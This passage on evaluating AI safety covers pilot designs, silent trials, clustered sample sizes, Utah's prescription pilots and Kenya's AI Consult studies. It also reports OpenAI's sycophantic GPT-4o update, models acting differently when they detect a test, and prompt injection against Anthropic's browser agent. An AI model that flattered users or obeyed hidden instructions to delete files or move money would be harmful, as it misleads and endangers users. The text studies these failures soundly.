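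Developers can also apply the idea to a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines methods for steering a model's behaviour with statistical techniques for rare events to estimate how often the unsteered model would give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. This takes far fewer attempts than asking the same question repeatedly, but the result applies only to that prompt. An estimate for a whole product also depends on what users ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models for extreme use of computing resources and found that the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the mix of prompts. Past conversations may not reflect the mix a new model will receive if it can do things the old one could not. Williams and colleagues warn that reweighting those conversations would not reveal failures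 that only the new abilities make possible.

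## Pilot deployments and their controls

A pilot deployment shows how a product works with real users, while keeping their number small enough to limit the damage if it works badly. Unlike prepared cases and replayed conversations, it includes what users do with an answer, such as asking follow-up questions that no tester thought of. Live use also matters because models may behave differently when they detect a test. But a pilot supports a claim of *improved* safety only if the developer has something fair to compare its results with.

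### What each design compares

The company with the health chat assistant could offer its new version to 500 volunteers for a month and have doctors check the answers. If 1% of the answers are unsafe, the company doesn't know whether the new version is safer than the old one, because nobody tested the old one under the same conditions. This *uncontrolled pilot* also may not give a reliable rate of unsafe answers for the new version. Volunteers may be healthier than other users and ask easier questions. Staff who read every conversation may correct a bad answer before it does harm. Users may also be more cautious with the product in its first month than in its sixth.

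A *before-and-after comparison* uses the old version's earlier results as the control. If every user switches, the company no longer depends on volunteers, but the season could explain the result, as in the earlier flu example. Companies also tend to fix a product after a bad month, and the month after an unusually bad one is likely to be better even if the fix does nothing. Records from many months before and after the change help to rule this out, but they don't help if the company also hired more reviewers in the week it updated the model, since either change could explain the improvement.

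In *shadow mode*, both versions respond to the same live cases at the same time, but users see only the old version's answers. A difference between the two therefore can't be due to the season or the choice of users. The design can't show what people would have done with the new answers, so it gives no direct evidence about harm. It also suits a chat assistant less well than a tool that makes one prediction per patient, because every message a user sends after the first is a reply to the old version, and nobody knows how a conversation with the new one would have continued.

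A *staged rollout* gives the new version to a small group first and to larger groups later. The company can then compare people who have it with people still waiting for it over the same weeks. But if the company starts with volunteers or its best-staffed clinics, that choice could explain a good result. Randomizing the order removes most of this bias. A small first stage will also usually miss rare harms.

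An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to one of the two versions over the same weeks, which controls for seasonal effects and differences between users. But companies often run these tests briefly and measure whatever their software records automatically, such as ratings and return visits. Users may like a version at first because it is new, and an unsafe answer that pleases them improves that version's results.

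A *randomised trial* assigns users in the same way, but it follows a written protocol and measures an outcome that matters, such as late arrivals at hospital. It gives the fairest comparison, but only for the conditions of the trial. If doctors check every answer in both groups, the trial measures the difference between the versions under supervision, and the difference may be larger without it. Results from volunteers may not apply to other people. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the result is an average across the model before and after the update.

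### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

Assigning patients individually doesn't always keep the tool from influencing the control group's care. A clinician who sees a tool's warning about one patient, as in the Kenyan clinics, may remember it when treating the next, even if that patient is in the control group. Researchers can avoid this by assigning clinicians or whole clinics to one group or the other, but they then need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and each extra one adds less information.

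The intraclass correlation (ICC), which earlier described agreement between raters, can also measure this similarity. Here it is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. If each clinician has *m* patients and σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, the variance of one clinician's average is

(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

For unrelated patients it would be just σ² / *m*. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the number by which researchers must multiply the sample size to keep the same precision.

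With 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.0056, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.0056, or about 1.5. A study that would otherwise need 6,000 patients needs about 9,000, spread across 100 clinicians. Even this small ICC raises the required sample by about half, because every patient shares a clinician with 89 others. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect would be 5.45 and the study would need almost 33,000 patients.

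Each additional patient per clinician adds less information than the one before. With the smaller ICC, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 60 unrelated patients, 900 provide as much as 149, and no number can provide more than 179. Recruiting more clinicians is usually better. A company that ignores clustering will report a confidence interval that is too narrow, less than half the correct width if the design effect is 5.45. If a pilot has only two clinics, one with the tool and one without, no number of patients can separate the tool's effect from the other differences between the clinics.

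### Silent trials in health care

Health researchers call a shadow-mode evaluation a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney has a blockage. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen baby with a blockage above one without. On live cases the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The new cases differed in the babies' ages, in which kidney had the blockage and in the format of the images. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases. Clinicians never saw the failed model's predictions, so the model could not affect any baby's treatment.

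Silent trials are still uncommon. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, found 75 in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology. Few live studies of any kind cover products like chatbots. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered clinical trials of AI and found almost none of generative or semi-autonomous systems.

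The silent trials mostly report technical accuracy, such as AUC. They often leave out how people would work with the tool and what patients and staff think of it, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an online summary of the review. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports wide variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists. A vendor's statement that its product "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without details of the trial. *STEP* applies the term only to a frozen system, but a vendor could use it for a system adjusted every week.

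*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British hospital study, was a strict silent trial in which radiologists could not see the AI's output. This protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought, but it also meant the study could not measure how often radiologists would have accepted a wrong suggestion. *AI as an intervention* accordingly places silent trials before randomised trials, which can measure what happens to patients. Silent trials are still useful to a hospital considering a tool developed elsewhere, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, present them as a source of local evidence.

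### What to decide before a pilot starts

A pilot's protocol should name one primary outcome, for the same reason that a company should choose its main comparison before testing on prepared cases. A small pilot might include no late arrivals at hospital, so the company may have to use unsafe answers as a surrogate outcome and limit its claim to them.

The protocol also needs stopping rules. Some events, such as a death that may be connected with an answer, should pause the pilot at once. For more common problems, the protocol should fix the stopping threshold and the dates for checking the data. If the company checks the data ten times at even intervals and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally safe versions. Stricter thresholds at the early checks correct for this. A company can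 reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to announce a benefit.

An independent safety board should check each group's results while the pilot is running, without sharing them with the people who build and sell the product during that time. The board needs the power to pause the pilot, because if it can only give advice, the company can weigh that advice against a launch date.

Freezing the model is the simplest way to handle updates, but a security flaw may force a change. The company should record which version handled each conversation, and the protocol should specify which changes restart the count of supervised cases. If the model changes after 200 of 250 supervised cases, only the last 50 are direct evidence about the version that will later work unsupervised.

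Finally, the protocol should specify a result that would block wider release. "No significant increase in unsafe answers" is a poor rule, because a small pilot passes it easily. If doctors check 1,000 answers from each version and find 20 unsafe ones in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 percentage points better to 1.2 points worse, so the true rate could have risen from 2% to 3.2%. A better rule allows release only if the whole interval lies below an agreed limit on the increase. With a limit of half a percentage point, the company would need at least 6,000 answers from each version.

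### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

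Neither random assignment nor a larger test could have prevented this mistake, because OpenAI measured the wrong things. Its A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A flattering chatbot can do well on all of these. The update had also added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards used in training, so the A/B tests partly checked whether the model had learned to win approval.

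The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the update to a small share of them over the weekend would have exposed far fewer people. But it might not have revealed the problem, since the A/B test had already given the update to a small group without revealing it.

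OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. Volunteers can describe problems that ratings miss, but their reports won't show how common those problems are among other users. OpenAI did not publish the size, length or numerical results of the original A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for release was.

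### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a limited 2025 release of a browser extension that lets the company's Claude models act on web pages. The main danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email to make the AI delete files, steal data or move money. Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of attacks succeeded without special safeguards, compared with 11.2% with them.

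These figures come from Anthropic's attacks on its own product. The company published them when it announced the pilot, so they could not include results from the pilot's users. The safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate by 53%, but more than one attack in ten still succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the figures on his blog and called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. If Anthropic ran each case once, about 29 attacks succeeded without safeguards and 14 with them, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 13% to 73%. Anthropic may have run some cases more than once, since 11.2% of 123 is not a whole number. Cases from the same scenario also resemble each other, so the 123 cases provide less information than 123 unrelated attacks would.

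Later attack success rates are much lower. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to work. These attacks differed from those behind the earlier 11.2%, so the two figures can't be used to calculate an improvement. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack had succeeded against three newer models in the test first developed for the pilot. If that test still had 123 cases and each ran once, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as 2.4%. Anthropic had also had time to learn from the original attacks, while real attackers invent new ones.

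Internal tests are still the right way to measure resistance to attack, because few users in a small pilot would encounter a real attack and some victims wouldn't notice. A pilot can add information about which attacks people encounter and whether they read a request before approving a risky action, neither of which Anthropic's published success rates cover.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

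Utah lets companies test AI services under temporary exemptions from state rules. One of them, Doctronic, began a pilot in January 2026 in which its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The AI checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases for the pilot.

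| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Highest plausible rate of serious errors after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

The last column applies the rule of three, assumes one renewal per patient and treats all medicines alike. But 250 patients is little more than one per medicine, so some medicines could reach phase two without a single supervised renewal. Phase two may also turn out weaker than the agreement requires, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases.

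The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it provides for no control group and sets no pass marks. Officials therefore have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

The first five months of data all came from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is generous because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise it. Neither physician approved the remaining 3% on the available information, and in later phases such renewals could reach patients before any physician had seen them.

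The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that pharmacy records do not reliably include laboratory results or new diagnoses. A reviewer could easily approve a renewal without knowing about a recent kidney problem. The state has begun an independent review, but outside physicians will have the same difficulty if they see only that information.

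Supervision also makes the pilot's safety record hard to interpret. About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That review is a good reason to consider phase one safe, but it is not evidence that the AI would be safe without a physician.

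The state's memorandum acknowledges that nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. It says monitoring should help, but monitoring can't show how the same people would have fared with an ordinary renewal. The memorandum also argues that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information, since busy clinics approve them in batches and pharmacists can extend some from dispensing records alone. A control group would test that argument. Utah could randomly assign applicants to the AI or a telehealth clinician and have blinded physicians review both sets of renewals. If the reviewers also questioned 3% of the clinicians' renewals, the AI's 3% would be much less worrying.

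The product is changing. In May the state proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding screening questions and regular physician visits for several riskier medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs. These changes probably protect patients, but the early results come from a different version of the service. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the 91% agreement rate will no longer apply.

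Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026 and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In one of them, Nolla Health's AI chooses a first treatment for acne from eight creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Even if the reviewers found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. Doctronic's larger first phase could still miss a serious error rate of 1.2%, which would be far too high for the blood thinners on its list.

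## One clinical tool, two studies: a company-funded pilot and a randomised trial

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult in both a company-funded pilot and a randomised trial. The tool warns clinicians about possible errors. In July 2025 Penda and OpenAI announced that clinicians who used it in the pilot had made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In June 2026 the trial's researchers reported no significant difference in how often patients' treatment failed. Penda had changed the tool very little between the two studies, so the results differ mainly because of how clinicians used it and what the researchers measured.

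### How the pilot worked

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. As the officer fills in the electronic record, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a possible danger that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice.

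From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to random assignment within each clinic. Some clinicians left Penda before the start, so the study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The tool ran in shadow mode for the control group, so Penda could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen.

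The paper's visit counts seem to contain a slip. It reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, which matches the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped. The slip is harmless, but the total overstates the evidence on errors, because physicians rated only a random sample of 5,666 visits. The headline results use only the rated visits from 1 March onwards, probably about 3,400. *Time* reported the reductions in errors as if they came from all 20,000 or so visits in each group.

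OpenAI paid for the study, chose the 108 physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or even that Penda was testing one. They scored each record from 1 to 5 on the patient's history, the investigations, the diagnosis and the treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Nobody settled their disagreements, and each rating counted for half.

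The paper emphasises relative reductions, but it also reports how many visits it takes to avoid one error. Together, these figures give the approximate error rates.

| Errors in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
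| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. Agreement between the physicians was low, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, but random rating errors tend to hide an improvement, so this is not a good reason to dismiss the result. The intervals in the table don't account for each clinician seeing many patients. When Korom and colleagues allowed for this, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors hardly changed, but the reduction in history-taking errors fell to 25.3%.

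OpenAI also projected in its announcement that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. It got that figure by applying the study's result to all 400,000 annual visits. But 40% of the visits during the pilot were not part of the study, mostly because they were visits in which clinicians write few notes, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines. Without such visits, the projection would be below 20,000.

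A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the written record. By the end of the pilot, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks the same questions but writes down more of the answers will get a better score for history-taking, although the patient's care is the same. Blinding the physicians doesn't help, because the difference is in the notes.

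### What coaching added

During February, Penda trained clinicians to use AI Consult and fixed technical problems, but it did not press them to act on the warnings, and many ignored the warnings. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, although only one group could see the warnings. From March, managers and experienced colleagues coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each of them how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The share fell to 20% in that group and stayed near 40% in the control group.

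| Relative reduction in errors | February (induction) | March and April (coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect once coaching began. A rough calculation from their intervals supports this only for history-taking, and only narrowly. Chance could explain the changes for diagnosis and treatment, and the reduction in investigation errors became smaller. Coaching also coincided with other changes. By March, Penda had made the tool faster and improved its instructions, and the clinicians had had a month's practice.

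Coaching clearly changed how clinicians responded to warnings, since the share left unresolved halved within weeks. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects the tool combined with coaching, and a clinic that installed only the software might see a reduction closer to February's 4%. Coaching also gave clinicians a reason to write notes that would pass GPT-4o's checks, which may help explain the larger improvements in the language models' ratings.

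### What happened to the pilot's patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients in each group did not answer, and they may have fared differently from those who did, so Korom and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

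The physicians' ratings did not always match the patients' behaviour. Patients prescribed a medicine that a physician judged inappropriate were *less* likely to seek further care outside Penda (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied when they received the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it. If so, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could improve care and still lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

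Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the pilot, seven in the tool group and five in the control group. Each group had one death. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the hidden tool had produced several red warnings. In the tool group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. This was during the induction period, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but 12 voluntary reports from nearly 40,000 visits cannot show how often harm occurred.

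### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after the pilot ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on a newer release of GPT-4o than in the pilot. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. But OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, and two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

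| | Pilot | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Main outcome | Errors in the written record | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Visits or patients with that outcome | 5,666 rated visits | 9,347 patients |
| Who judged it | 108 physicians chosen by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and rankings | No extra incentives |

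Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and kept trying when nobody answered. They lost contact with about 1% of patients, 61 in the tool group and 29 in the control group. With numbers this small, the imbalance matters only if treatment failed unusually often among the missing patients.

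The six physicians had 10 to 16 years of clinical experience in Kenya. Two of them independently reviewed a summary of each reported event, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. They decided whether the event was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original visit. They discussed any disagreements, and a third physician decided those they couldn't resolve, so each event received a single verdict, unlike in the pilot. But the panel could judge only events that the researchers had learned about, so it would usually miss a wrong prescription that caused no noticeable trouble.

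Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 23% lower with the tool. This corresponds to an *odds ratio* of 0.77, which is the odds in the tool group divided by the odds in the control group. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

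### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen when one group has more of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. The two groups were similar in size overall, but not at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

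| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the tool group went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids the problem by comparing patients within clinics. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with many failures affect it less than they do the raw rates.

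The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures. The trial's tables list patients by clinic but not failures, so readers cannot check from them how much of the reversal comes from the uneven numbers. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

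News coverage gave readers opposite impressions of the result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), republished from the US broadcaster NPR, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers are based, gave only the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0% in its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Giving both the percentage decrease and the raw rates, and explaining why they differ, would have prevented the confusion.

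### Whether the trial showed that the tool was safe

Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool "was safe", but in the discussion they warn that the lack of a difference between the groups is not evidence of equal safety, that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm, and that they had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance. The university's press release begins with the abstract's conclusion and leaves out these warnings.

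A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is at most an agreed amount, called the margin, worse than the existing one. To pass, the whole confidence interval has to be better than that limit, as with the release rule for a pilot.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 patients | 94 patients | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
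| Hospitalisation or death | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

If the researchers had agreed beforehand to accept at most a 25% increase in the odds, the tool would have passed for treatment failure, where the interval extends only to an 8% increase. It would have failed for hospitalisation or death, where the odds could have nearly doubled. The trial therefore offers fair reassurance about ordinary treatment failures but very little about the worst outcomes. To rule out one extra hospitalisation or death per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 57,000 patients in each group, before accounting for patients who share a clinician.

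Non-inferiority trials have another weakness. When clinicians ignore a tool, or the control group picks up its advice from colleagues, the groups become more alike. This makes both benefit and harm harder to detect, so a badly run trial can make a dangerous product look as safe as the alternative. In this trial, clinicians disregarded nearly a quarter of the red warnings that the panel reviewed, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

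The panel also judged that none of the 33 serious adverse events was related to the tool. Case-by-case judgement works well for detecting a blatant mistake, such as a recommendation for a fatal dose, but less well for detecting when a clinician relaxes after a green signal and misses something, because the record of that visit looks like any other missed diagnosis.

### Safe advice and what clinicians did with it

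The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs from red warnings. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. The last two categories total 4.2%, or 42 outputs. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 of the outputs were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 cases involved advice that the panel considered safe. Clinicians apparently erred most often by not following good advice closely enough.

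This review covered only red warnings, so it does not show how often the tool failed to warn of a danger. In the pilot, the reviewing physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits in which the tool's final signal on treatment was green, compared with 68.1% when it was red. The signals were informative, but a green one was far from a guarantee that treatment was correct. Some of the errors may be misjudgments by these physicians, who often disagreed with one another.

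*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had used it. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated 37 of those concerns as major, though a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result. The 7.8% and the trial's 4.2% come from different versions of the tool, kinds of output and reviewers, so the lower rate in the trial does not show that the tool improved.

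Penda's own quality team had previously audited 100 outputs from the button-operated version. It could assess 99 of them and judged none harmful, and OpenAI repeated this result in its announcement. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful by the team's standard, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The team probably defined harm more narrowly than the outside physicians did, or was more lenient towards its own product.

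In the 2024 visits, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, though the two figures are hard to compare. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" such advice by leaving the plan alone, whereas following beneficial advice meant changing it. The two percentages also seem to have different kinds of denominator. The 22% matches the share of all risky initial notes that clinicians improved, including some for which the tool offered no useful advice. Among only the cases in which it did, the figure is about 25%.

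These visits had no control group, so they cannot show whether patients would have been safer without the tool. But they illustrate why counting good and bad advice is not enough, because a tool that is right far more often than wrong can still do little good if clinicians mostly ignore its good advice.

### Better notes without a detectable benefit

The trial's panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits, with results similar to the pilot's. Clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. The improvement in written records therefore also appeared with a different funder, different physicians and no extra coaching. Some of the better writing may have come from GPT-4o, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record.

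One reading of the two studies is that the tool improved the quality of the record, a surrogate outcome, but did little for patients. The trial's more specific measures of care support this reading. Among patients with fever, antibiotic use was correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. The tool did not significantly change how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, or how often they prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly. If better treatment plans had led to much better treatment, some of these measures should have improved, though several are based on few patients.

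A similar experiment in Nigeria provides stronger support. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out that physicians who read only the record cannot know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. The researchers asked health workers at two clinics in Kano to write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a language model. An on-site physician examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians separately rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes.

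| Who judged the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from notes | 59 | 63% | 15.8 percentage points fewer |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | 3.6 points fewer, not significant |
| On-site physicians, main sample | 450 | 64% | 0.9 points fewer, not significant |

The physicians who had met the patients saw hardly any improvement, while those who had read only the notes saw a large one. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more of the patients who had these conditions.

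The comparison between the two groups of physicians is less certain than the overall result. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after the feedback. The difference between the groups is also just short of statistical significance. The academic physicians may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic physicians' longer training may have made them more aware of the long-term danger. But in the main sample of 450, the on-site physicians' result is precise enough to make a 16-point improvement very unlikely.

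Users' opinions did not reveal the problem in Nigeria either. After 95% of visits, health workers reported the feedback had helped them provide better care. In the Kenyan pilot, every clinician in the tool group who answered a survey thought AI Consult had improved their care, and OpenAI included this in its announcement. Clinicians can judge whether a tool is pleasant to use and seems sensible, but they rarely find out what would have happened to the patient without it.

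Alternatively, AI Consult may have helped patients, but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The pilot had given little reason to expect so large an effect. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, a 13% reduction in errors would lower the failure rate only from 2% to about 1.7%, unless the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston also pointed out in the university's press release that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. The pilot's physicians found treatment errors in over half of the visits without the tool, but treatment failed in only 2% of the trial's control group.

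Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Clinicians received none of the extra incentives that had made the pilot's clinicians take warnings seriously. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Penda employs little more than 100 clinical officers, so many in the trial's control group had probably used the tool during the pilot. The pilot's clinicians learned from it, and the share of their visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians in the control group kept those habits, the measured difference between the trial's two groups would have been smaller.

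Neither reading is proven, but the evidence favours a small benefit or none over a large one. The trial's interval rules out the halving of treatment failures that it was planned to detect. A 13% reduction and no reduction both fit the data comfortably. In March 2026, before the trial's results appeared, the Devex commentary *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warned against "premature celebration" of the pilot. The warning was justified because the pilot supports a claim about errors in records, but the announcement invited readers to assume that patients had benefited.

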